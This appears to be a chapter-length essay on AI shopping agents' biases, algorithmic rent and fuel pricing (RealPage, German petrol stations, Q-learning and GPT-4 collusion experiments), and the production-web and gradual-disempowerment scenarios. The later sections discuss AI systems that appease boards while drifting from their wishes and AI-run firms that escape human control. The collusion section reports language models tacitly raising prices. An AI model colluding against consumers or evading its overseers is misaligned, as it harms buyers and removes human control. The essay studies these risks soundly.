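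*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between real New York hotels. Five small or older models nearly always took whichever hotel came first. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, but in different ways. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini averaged $393 on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for an extra point in a hotel's review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay $500 more. A travel company that switched to the smaller model to save on computing could therefore change which hotels its customers stay in.

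Some of these preferences could cause drift. Even after Kireyev adjusted for neighbourhood, 7 of the 23 models preferred each of the five large hotel chains to comparable independent hotels. If agents with that preference made a large share of bookings, independent hotels would gradually lose business, even though no traveller had asked for a chain.

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues extended the mock-shop study to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. They again found that position effects varied between models, and they warn that sales could become concentrated among a few sellers.

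### How one update could move a category's revenue

Suppose that people spend $1 billion a year on office lamps, AI agents make a fifth of the purchases by value, and one model accounts for half of those. That model then decides how to spend $100 million. Before an update it chooses brand A 30% of the time, and afterwards 20%. The share of the category's revenue that moves is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%, or $10 million a year.

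If brand A also has 8% of the remaining $900 million, its total sales fall from $102 million to $92 million, which could wipe out its profit. In the equation for Claude Sonnet 4, the drop from 30% to 20% is equivalent to a fall of only about 0.11 stars in brand A's rating. A change like the one that affected the Fitbit watch would shift $25 million in sales.

An update to a shopping agent's model can change what many shoppers buy on the same day, which rarely happens with human tastes. This is a form of algorithmic monoculture, in which many buyers rely on the same model. A seller would find it hard to tell an update from a sudden loss of popularity. If each update favours different brands, the result is mostly volatility, which firms with plenty of cash or many products are better able to survive. The market drifts if successive models keep the same preference, for instance for products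 with many reviews.

### How much agents buy today

There is little sign that agents make close to a fifth of purchases today. In 2026, State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the technology, was still waiting for retailers to release the first hard figures on purchases completed by agents. Figures for "AI-influenced" sales are a poor substitute because they include purchases people make themselves after asking a chatbot for advice. The rules for payments by agents are also still developing. If agents made 1% of lamp purchases instead of 20%, the same update would move only $500,000, or 0.05% of the category's revenue.

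As agents become more common, the effect could stay limited if shoppers use many different models, if shops vary the order in which they list products, or if shoppers tell agents what they want. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and said the shopper was price-sensitive, the advantage of the "Overall Pick" label almost disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, although some position effects remained. Such instructions only help if people give them, and many will use an agent because they don't want to think about the purchase.

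The effect of AI shopping agents will depend largely on who controls them. A summary by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, compares an agent supplied by a retailer to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient but not the customer's own. The retailer has reason to design the agent to favour its own interests. A shopper's own agent could compare sellers across many websites, and would find the kettle at $32. Sellers would then gain more from charging less outside Amazon, and the Featured Offer would have less influence. Amazon has reason to resist this, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users.

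## Shared pricing software in rental housing and petrol

Amazon can influence prices on other websites because so many sellers depend on it. Landlords and petrol stations don't depend on one company in this way, but many let software set or suggest their prices. This can raise prices across a sector, moving money from customers to firms, even without any agreement between the firms.

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each choose between a margin of 10 cents a litre and one of 6 cents. Their daily profits are:

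| | B charges 10 cents | B charges 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 10 cents | A €500, B €500 | A €150, B €540 |
| A charges 6 cents | A €540, B €150 | A €330, B €330 |

On any single day, a station earns more with a 6-cent margin whatever the other station does, so two stations that ignored the future would both choose it. Suppose B's software detects a cut by A within an hour and matches it for the other nine hours of the day. A earns €54 in the first hour and €33 in each of the rest, a total of €351 instead of €500, so it has no reason to cut. With both margins at 10 cents rather than 6, customers pay €400 a day more for the 10,000 litres they buy, and the two stations together earn €340 more. If B's owner checked prices only once a day, A could gain €40 before B responded.

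This is tacit collusion, and it is usually legal, because competition law mainly targets agreements. Amazon's alleged Project Nessie also relied on rivals' automatic responses. The two stations could also reach 10 cents if both followed price recommendations from one program that maximised their combined profit. The dispute over American rents is largely about whether something like this happened.

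### From a landlord's data to a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells three programs for setting rents: AI Revenue Management, the older YieldStar, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) calculate from RealPage's figures that landlords used these programs for about 4.2 million flats in 2023, roughly a fifth of those in American apartment buildings.

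Before the government's settlement with RealPage, the first two programs drew on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage collected this data from the software that landlords use to run their buildings, and much of it was confidential information about competing buildings. LRO relied on figures that landlords typed in themselves, which sometimes included confidential data too.

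In AI Revenue Management, one model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat. Two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal rent and one after. The program uses these predictions, along with a target number of leases for each floor plan, to calculate a recommended rent. Rules called guardrails can override the result. One raises the rent once a floor plan reaches its target occupancy. According to the government, the software also never recommended less than a minimum calculated from competitors' data, although it could exceed a maximum calculated the same way.

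The building's manager then sees two buttons, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". The government alleged that RealPage pressed customers to turn on automatic acceptance, and that managers who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason for each floor plan. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations, so the software effectively set most rents even though landlords were free to ignore it.

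A lower target number of leases leads to a higher rent and more empty flats. Whether this is profitable depends on what competitors do. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but that the loss would be only 1.3% if all the apartment buildings in their data did so.

Suppose a landlord lets 95 of 100 flats at $1,500 a month and spends $1,040 a month on each flat let. For a landlord acting alone, $1,500 is the best rent. If only this landlord raised the rent by 5%, about 80 flats would stay let, and monthly profit would fall from $43,700 to $42,800. If every building raised its rent by 5%, the landlord would still let about 89 flats, and profit would rise to about $47,600. A program that set every customer's rent using tenants' response to a shared increase would therefore recommend higher rents and leave more flats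 empty. RealPage has not published enough about its formula for outsiders to know whether it used that response or the response to one landlord's increase.

### The evidence on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim matched records of which management companies adopted pricing software, and when, with annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They wanted to separate two possible effects. The software might help landlords respond faster to the market, or it might set rents that maximise its users' combined profit. The first two columns compare users of the software with other landlords in the same market, and the third compares users in different neighbourhoods.

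| | Recession | Recovery | More neighbours on the same software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if software speeds up responses | lower rents, fewer vacancies | higher rents, more vacancies | rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Prediction if software maximises joint profit | higher rents, more vacancies | higher rents, more vacancies | rents rise, occupancy falls |
| Observed | lower rents, fewer vacancies | higher rents, more vacancies | rents rose, occupancy fell |

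The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive, and it means some tenants paid less because of the software. Faster responses alone don't easily explain the last column. Strong local demand doesn't explain it either, because it would have filled the buildings. But neighbourhoods with many users might also have had higher costs for unrelated reasons, so Calder-Wang and Kim ran a further test in ten cities.

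The test estimates landlords' costs from their rents. A model of how renters choose flats gives the markup that each landlord would charge if it acted alone, and the markup if all users of the same software acted together. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's costs. The true cost of letting a flat should not depend on how closely the flat resembles its rivals, so the test supports whichever theory gives cost estimates that are less related to that resemblance.

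The test results for 2009 to 2017 supported joint pricing among RealPage's users, with a score of 2.93, and among LRO's users, with a score of 2.67. Scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. There was no significant evidence of joint pricing between the two groups. The result for all users after RealPage bought LRO was inconclusive, which fits the company's statement that it kept the two databases separate.

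Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the average rent charged by users of the software in 2019, up from $14 in 2009. The figure would have been $53 if RealPage had coordinated rents among all its customers. Across 4.2 million flats, $25 a month comes to about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, published a larger estimate. Its *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The CEA assumed that landlords with the same software coordinated, and relied on Calder-Wang and Kim's work to justify this, so its estimate does not independently confirm their findings.

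CEA (2024) also used a cruder method. In its appendix, it took two figures from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, in which a 1% rise in rent reduces demand by 4.79% for one building and by 1.93% for the whole market. It then drew a straight line between them based on the software's market share. If one program covers a quarter of a city's flats, demand falls by about 4.1% for each 1% rise in rent, which implies rents nearly 5% higher than under independent pricing. With the revised figures from 2026, the same calculation implies rents more than 8% higher. Because the estimate is so sensitive to these inputs, it shows only the rough scale of the problem. The $25 figure deserves more weight because it comes from a model of which buildings renters see as alternatives.

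### RealPage's reply and other explanations

RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, that the company believes its use of data has lowered rents and reduced vacancies. RealPage also maintains that its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents, and that landlords may change or ignore its recommendations. The recession figures partly support the claim about rents and vacancies, but during the recovery, landlords using the software charged higher rents and had more vacancies than comparable landlords. Prosecutors' most striking example is a landlord who raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, but this is weak evidence without a comparison with similar buildings.

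Landlords can also have innocent reasons to leave a flat empty. In an article on PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol point out that a landlord who lets a flat today gives up the chance of a higher rent next month. They also argue that coordination is worth little when buildings are nearly full, since a landlord with few empty flats could not take many of a rival's tenants. That would help explain why the $25 estimate is small, but it does not by itself explain why vacancies rose where more neighbours used the same program.

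Sharing information can also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about demand may each choose a different price than they otherwise would. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion.

High rents could also result from a statistical mistake. Rents tend to rise when demand is strong, so past data contain many high rents alongside full buildings. A program that fails to correct for this will underestimate how many tenants a rent increase drives away, and will recommend rents that are too high to every customer. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, so they list this as one of several possible causes. It would be a clear case of algorithmic monoculture leading to drift, because every landlord using the program would get the same bad advice and think it was good.

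### The federal settlement

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them. It pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use public data and the landlord's own records, but generally not other landlords' private data.
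- RealPage may train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases.
- Existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models may not use private data to make even that distinction.
- Landlords must choose their own settings for automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not require or reward acceptance.
- The software may not artificially lower the target number of leases.
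- Recommendations must be able to go as far below the price floor as above the ceiling. If the range is $1,400 to $1,600 and the software may go 5% above it, to $1,680, it must also be able to go down to $1,330.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and the government may inspect the software's code. The judgment would last seven years, although the government could end it after four. The government still supported the terms after receiving eight public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026).

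These terms deal thoroughly with current private data and with rules that favoured rent increases, but they do not stop thousands of competing landlords from using the same models. If those models underestimate how strongly tenants react to rents, RealPage could comply fully and still recommend rents that are too high across the country. The monitor checks how RealPage uses data and designs its features, but the terms do not require anyone to measure the effect on rents.

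States and renters have pursued separate claims. *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (Law360) reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their case moot. Renters had sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements of those claims in October 2026. The nearly $360 million is less than four months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for 2019.

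### State laws and free speech

New York went further than the federal settlement. Its ban took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). Newsday reports that the law covers any program that advises landlords on rents, renewals, how full a building should be or other lease terms. The law therefore applies to the recommendations themselves, while the settlement mostly restricts the data used to produce them.

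RealPage sued before New York's rent software law took effect. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that the software gives advice, which the US constitution protects as speech. A federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement but found the company only "marginally" likely to win on this point, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked the judge to reconsider, Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reported. RealPage opposed the request, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* notes that the order covers only part of the law.

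Another New York law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and it has fared better in court so far. Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025) reports that a federal court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law on 8 October 2025. The retail trade association that brought the challenge has appealed, and NRF (2026) argues that the judge applied the wrong legal test. Disclosure may be easier to defend than a ban, but it would do little to help a tenant if every nearby building used the same program.

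California chose a third approach. Since January 2026, its competition law has prohibited firms in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and from coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. The law may be safer from a free-speech challenge because it does not restrict ordinary advice, but it would not cover a landlord who freely accepts every recommendation without having agreed to anything.

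### German petrol stations

Calder-Wang and Kim know of only one earlier study that looked for algorithmic collusion in a real market. That study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, which must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software that could learn became widely available there in 2017, but there was no list of stations that had bought it.

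The researchers inferred that a station had adopted the software from sudden, lasting shifts in how often it changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened at about the same time. Stations in promising locations might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make it look more profitable than it was. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than local conditions.

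Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor after they adopted the pricing software. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted it and rose if both did. In areas with three stations, margins rose only when all three had adopted it. An early draft from 2020 put the rise in two-station areas at 28%. Better demand forecasting should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the difference suggests that competition weakened.

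The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. A built-in rule to match rivals or keep prices high would have had an effect within days or weeks. A long delay would be expected if the programs had to learn, through many price changes, that a cut brings in extra customers only briefly before the other station responds.

The delay could have other causes. Owners may have taken months to trust the software and let it act freely, or its supplier may have changed it. Errors in the inferred adoption dates would also make a sudden change look gradual. Because the researchers could not see which program each station used, they could not rule out that some pairs shared a supplier. The evidence that competition weakened is therefore stronger than the evidence that learning was the cause.

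### Pricing programs in the laboratory

Simulations can show whether learning alone is enough for pricing programs to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete as sellers of similar products. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices. It could see only the previous round's prices and learned from its own profits. The programs were not instructed to cooperate and could not communicate.

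If each seller would earn €223,000 a year under competition and €337,000 if the two acted as a monopoly, each program would typically earn about €320,000, which is 85% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. To find out how the programs kept profits this high, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round. Over the next few rounds, both raised their prices back to near the old level. The program that had cut its price first almost always lost more during this short price war than it had gained from the cut.

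The return to high prices matters as much as the punishment. A program that kept its price low forever after one cut would reduce its own profits too, and a single price tried at random could end the high prices permanently. If the punishment is brief, high prices can return after an occasional mistake. But *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that stability in such experiments depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

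Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with language models. In each round, a model read recent prices and profits and its own notes, and set a price. Two copies of GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions did not mention collusion. A small change in the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the wording stressed long-run profit alone than when it also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With the first wording, the models wrote more often about avoiding a price war.

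A shop owner could easily give the first instruction without thinking of collusion. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently, but they are unlikely to be worse at working out that a price war would hurt profits. *Institutional AI* describes another experiment, in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets between them without communicating.

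### How far the laboratory results apply

Training time is the most obvious objection. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program might not cope well with real rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones. Language models avoid most of the delay because their general training already covers what a price war is.

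Simplified markets are a more serious problem. In the main experiment, two identical sellers faced the same customers and costs in every round. When Calvano and colleagues added sellers, the share of the possible gain that the programs captured fell from 85% to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs still did well with random demand and unequal costs. Nobody has shown that they would do well with dozens of sellers who use different methods and update them at different times, which is closer to most online retail.

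High margins should also attract new firms, which would bring prices down, but entry is easier in some sectors than in others. Anyone can start selling kettles online within weeks, but a new petrol station needs a site on the right road, and an apartment building takes years and requires planning permission. A new competitor may also prefer to charge slightly less than the existing high price instead of starting a price war. In cities that allow construction, inflated rents could lead to more building than tenants would otherwise pay for. Elsewhere, they would mostly make existing buildings more valuable. Neither the rental study nor the petrol study measured these effects, so the evidence does not yet show whether higher prices change what gets built.

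### Three routes and their remedies

| Route to high prices | How it works | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled private data | each firm's price reflects its rivals' confidential records | restrict which data the software may use |
| Common supplier | one program advises many competitors, and may treat them as one firm or repeat the same error for all | compare its recommendations with independent pricing, or limit its market share |
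| Independent learning | separate programs learn that price cuts do not pay | test programs against one another before use, or limit how quickly they can respond |

The federal settlement mainly addresses pooled private data. The same rule would achieve nothing at German petrol stations, because their prices are already public.

When competing firms use the same pricing software, the software's market share matters more than the firms' own. Officials measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly, and the US government treats anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim tested, ownership of apartment buildings scored below 80, while the same measure applied to software approached 3,000 in Seattle. A regulator looking only at ownership would have seen almost perfect competition.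 Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination between users of rival programs, which suggests that keeping suppliers separate helps prevent it.

The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that suppliers of pricing software have reason to recommend competitive prices, because a landlord would gain little from a program that priced its flats too high. The argument is persuasive when a supplier has few customers. As the supplier's market share grows, though, higher rents become profitable for its users as a group, and each of them will see good results and renew the subscription.

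Independent learning is the hardest route to deal with, since there may be no shared data, supplier or agreement to prohibit. Slowing the programs down should help in theory, because a station that cuts its price then has more time to win customers. Western Australia already requires petrol stations to announce each price a day ahead and keep it for 24 hours. But *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) found that BP gradually used these published prices in Perth to lead its competitors into regular weekly increases. The process took several years, and the firms did not use learning software.

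## The production web and gradual disempowerment

When software pushes up rents or petrol prices, people outside the sector can still respond, because courts, legislators and other industries don't depend on that software. In the two best-known accounts of drift across a whole economy, the production web and gradual disempowerment, automated systems come to run most industries, so this outside help is no longer available. Both are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has observed either.

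### Critch's story

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told the story of the production web in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with software companies selling a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and even settle quarrels. Firms that use it outperform their rivals, the rivals adopt it too, and some firms replace their chief executives with it.

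The most automated firms negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, and robotic factories that can make almost anything, eventually form a network that supplies all its own needs, called the production web. One of its members develops software that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

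At this stage most people are better off, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the firms have stopped using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay one another in digital currencies that leave regulators little to audit. Courts see no harm to consumers while prices are falling. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Each company roughly maximises production in its industry, although its real goals are encoded in many parameters that developers once tuned for good business results.

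By the time people are sure that those goals leave out human survival, they rely on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

The first steps resemble what some firms already do. Alibaba, for example, lets one program order all the goods it sells directly on Tmall. The later steps have much less support. No group of firms supplies all its own needs without human workers, and the story barely explains how software bought to make money for firms' owners comes to ignore them.

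### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

Critch wrote several versions of the story, all of which end with human extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, software organisations that negotiate by email take over within about two years.

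These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. The process is robust because it recovers when someone disturbs one part, and agent-agnostic because the result does not depend on who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away.

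Competition keeps pushing the production web toward more automation. Firms that keep their human managers lose orders to firms that don't, so correcting one firm's software changes which firms grow but doesn't slow automation overall. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and giving firms better ways to cooperate, as well as designing each system to give weight to human survival. He thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and probably necessary.

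The concept describes portfolio insurance in 1987 fairly well, since removing any one fund would have changed the total selling only slightly. But several stories with the same ending do not show that a process is robust, because their author chose the ending. Showing robustness would require measuring how much ground a firm loses to competitors when it automates less, which probably varies a great deal between industries.

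### Christiano's question about shareholders

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, challenged the story in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company would maximise production if its software was aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it tried to do what they wanted. He argued that such a company could automate fully, trade quickly and invest as much as its rivals, and still use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food was running short, its automated chief executive would warn the board and work as hard to secure food as electricity. He concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

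Critch replied that boards would give up control step by step. At first the automated chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, and rivals that skip them win business, so the board tells the program to act without consulting it. The program may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch cites competition law as one obstacle.

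Christiano sees a program that keeps its board content from day to day while moving away from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because small shortfalls multiply. If each version of a program preserves 99.99% of its owners' intentions when it hands over to the next, about 37% (0.9999^10,000) remains after 10,000 handovers, assuming nobody corrects the errors along the way. If each version also repairs some of the earlier mistakes, the total loss could stay small. Neither man had evidence about which outcome is more likely.

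Another participant, Carl Shulman, thought that governments would step in. He estimated that the United States, its main allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of its AI and computing. These governments can coerce the companies in their territory, and they are few enough to bargain with one another. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that the current course would kill the leaders too. Critch still gave a personal estimate of 10% or more for the chance that a race to the bottom ends in extinction this century.

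The story seems to depend on both faulty software and a failure to coordinate. Boards and governments would at least know what they were giving up if their software reported accurately. They could also catch many of the faults in imperfect software if a binding agreement required them to keep holding their meetings. Much of the dispute was about which failure is easier to prevent, and Critch accepted that work on alignment should continue.

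### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano also argued that competition eliminates human values very slowly. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one who also wants to live well reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. A more exact calculation gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the owner's wealth multiplies by

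10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the owner's share of the economy falls by only 31%.

However, the result depends heavily on owners reinvesting 95% of their income. An owner who reinvests only half of each year's income ends up with only about 105 times the original wealth, and their share falls by 99%. Christiano's argument therefore works only if people can live safely and well on a few per cent of the income from what they own. That is plausible for someone with a fortune in a fast-growing economy, but impossible for someone who owns nothing. The argument also depends on property rights holding, and on software that serves people being about as productive as software that does not.

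Critch doubted the last of these. He imagined a faction in one country that puts efficiency above everything else. Its firms grow faster, so people who dislike its values still copy its methods or invest in it to keep up. Christiano asked why the faction would be more productive if everyone could use equally good software. Critch answered that groups with a simple shared goal, such as producing more, find it easier to cooperate. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch's claim about cooperation is the weakest step in his argument, because the competition that drives the rest of his story would put firms that share their discoveries at a disadvantage.

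### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed a broader version of the argument, which they call gradual disempowerment. They distinguish two kinds of influence people have on the economy. Explicit influence comes from deliberate choices, such as what to buy, where to invest and whether to strike. Implicit influence comes from the fact that firms and states need people's work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if its leaders don't care about them. AI that could do the work would remove this implicit influence without anyone voting for the change.

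Firms have strong incentives to hand decisions to AI systems. An AI system works faster than a manager, and a company can copy it in minutes, while a person needs years of training. People who expect AI to do a job soon also have less reason to learn it, which adds to the pressure. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process and adds that switching the systems off becomes more disruptive over time, because people's livelihoods come to depend on them.

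Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual disempowerment argument and summarises how it extends beyond the economy. In this account, AI-generated content changes culture, and officials rely on AI until the state works efficiently with little democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes reinforce one another. For example, citizens whose work the state no longer needs are in a weaker position to demand a share of the profits from AI.

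In this argument, disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People are relatively disempowered if their share of wealth and influence falls, even if they grow richer. They are absolutely disempowered if they can no longer secure what they need, for instance because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment requires little more than continued automation of work, while absolute disempowerment also requires people to lose most of their claim on what machines produce.

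### How spending power could shift

An example shows how one could lead to the other. Suppose an economy's total income is 100, with 60 going to labour as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Households that live mainly on wages earn all the wages and own a tenth of the capital. The economy then grows fivefold while labour's share falls.

| | Start | Much work automated | Nearly all work automated |
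|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Total wages | 60 | 75 | 5 |
| Income of wage-earning households | 64 | 117.5 | 54.5 |
| Their share of all income | 64% | 23.5% | 10.9% |

In the middle column these households are 84% richer, but their share of income has fallen by almost two-thirds. A construction firm that builds for whoever can pay will now build mostly for others. In the last column the households are poorer than at the start, although the economy is five times as large. If the other buyers also push up the price of land, food will take a larger share of these households' smaller income.

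The case in the middle column is economically possible. In the growth model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), if AI can replace labour fairly easily but not too easily, wages rise but output grows faster, so labour's share falls. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models two opposing effects on that share. Automating more tasks shifts weight from human to artificial labour, while better tools make people more productive in the tasks that still need them. How labour's share changes depends on which effect is stronger, and the second could remain important for a long time.

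Ownership matters even more than labour's share. If the same households owned half of the capital, they would receive 57.5% of all income in the middle column and 50.5% in the last. As long as the remaining income belongs to other people, the result is extreme inequality, with a small group of humans in charge. For humanity as a whole to lose control, owners would also have to stop deciding how their capital is used.

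### Ownership and taxes

One of the main objections in Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) concerns who would receive the income from AI work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly make more copies, and competition will push those wages towards the cost of the computers. Governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson finds it much more plausible that power would become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

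Owners would also have a motive to intervene. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses corporations that people would own and AI systems would run, and notes that an owner would not willingly let the assets serve the AI's private goals. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control without resisting, but it holds only if owners can see what the money is paying for, and Critch's board members can't, even though they have the motive.

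In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that both property and taxation depend on the state, which would matter more once people could no longer live on wages. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings but can work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. Davidson wondered why the state would matter more, since everything already depends on it. The difference, as the co-author's example shows, is that most people can now fall back on wages if another source of income fails.

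People might also own the wrong assets. The same co-author observed that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant replied that such restrictions limit AI systems at least as much as people. The restrictions help explain why wealth might concentrate among well-connected investors, but they are weak evidence that it would pass to machines.

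Kulveit also argued that ownership on paper can outlast real control. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that English kings lost their powers through civil war and the overthrow of James II, which were highly visible events. The example shows that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real power, but the loss looks more like a takeover than drift.

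*Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil. Such a state no longer depends on its citizens' work and may neglect them, so the paper argues for passing the tax before governments lose the incentive. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund. Its example supports acting early and is evidence against the view that such revenue inevitably corrupts a state.

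### Consumers, opposition and AI advisers

Davidson expects people with money to keep shaping culture through what they watch and buy. If content harms its audience, others will see those people doing badly and imitate people who are flourishing instead. Kulveit objects that this treats tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes demand. Experiments with AI shopping agents suggest that AI can also shape demand more directly, because the model's preferences fill in whatever the shopper leaves unspecified. Consumer demand is therefore a weaker safeguard than consumers' share of spending implies, although nobody has measured by how much.

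Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the future is more likely to branch or reverse than to move steadily in one direction. He even suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

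Smaller cases of drift support part of this objection. Political pressure quickly led to a cap on PJM's capacity prices but few new power stations, so opposition does not guarantee that the problem gets solved. In Critch's version with automated banks, people also ask their governments to shut the firms down, but the governments fail because by then a shutdown would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. The crucial question is whether people would resist early enough, and Critch's story assumes that they would not.

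Davidson is more optimistic about timing, because a slow problem gives people a chance to study it and respond. He also expects truthful AI advisers to help leaders foresee problems. Relying on time and advice works well if harm is visible early and easy to reverse. But only part of a slow feedback loop's eventual effect is visible in the first years, and some changes, such as the loss of skilled workers, take a long time to undo.

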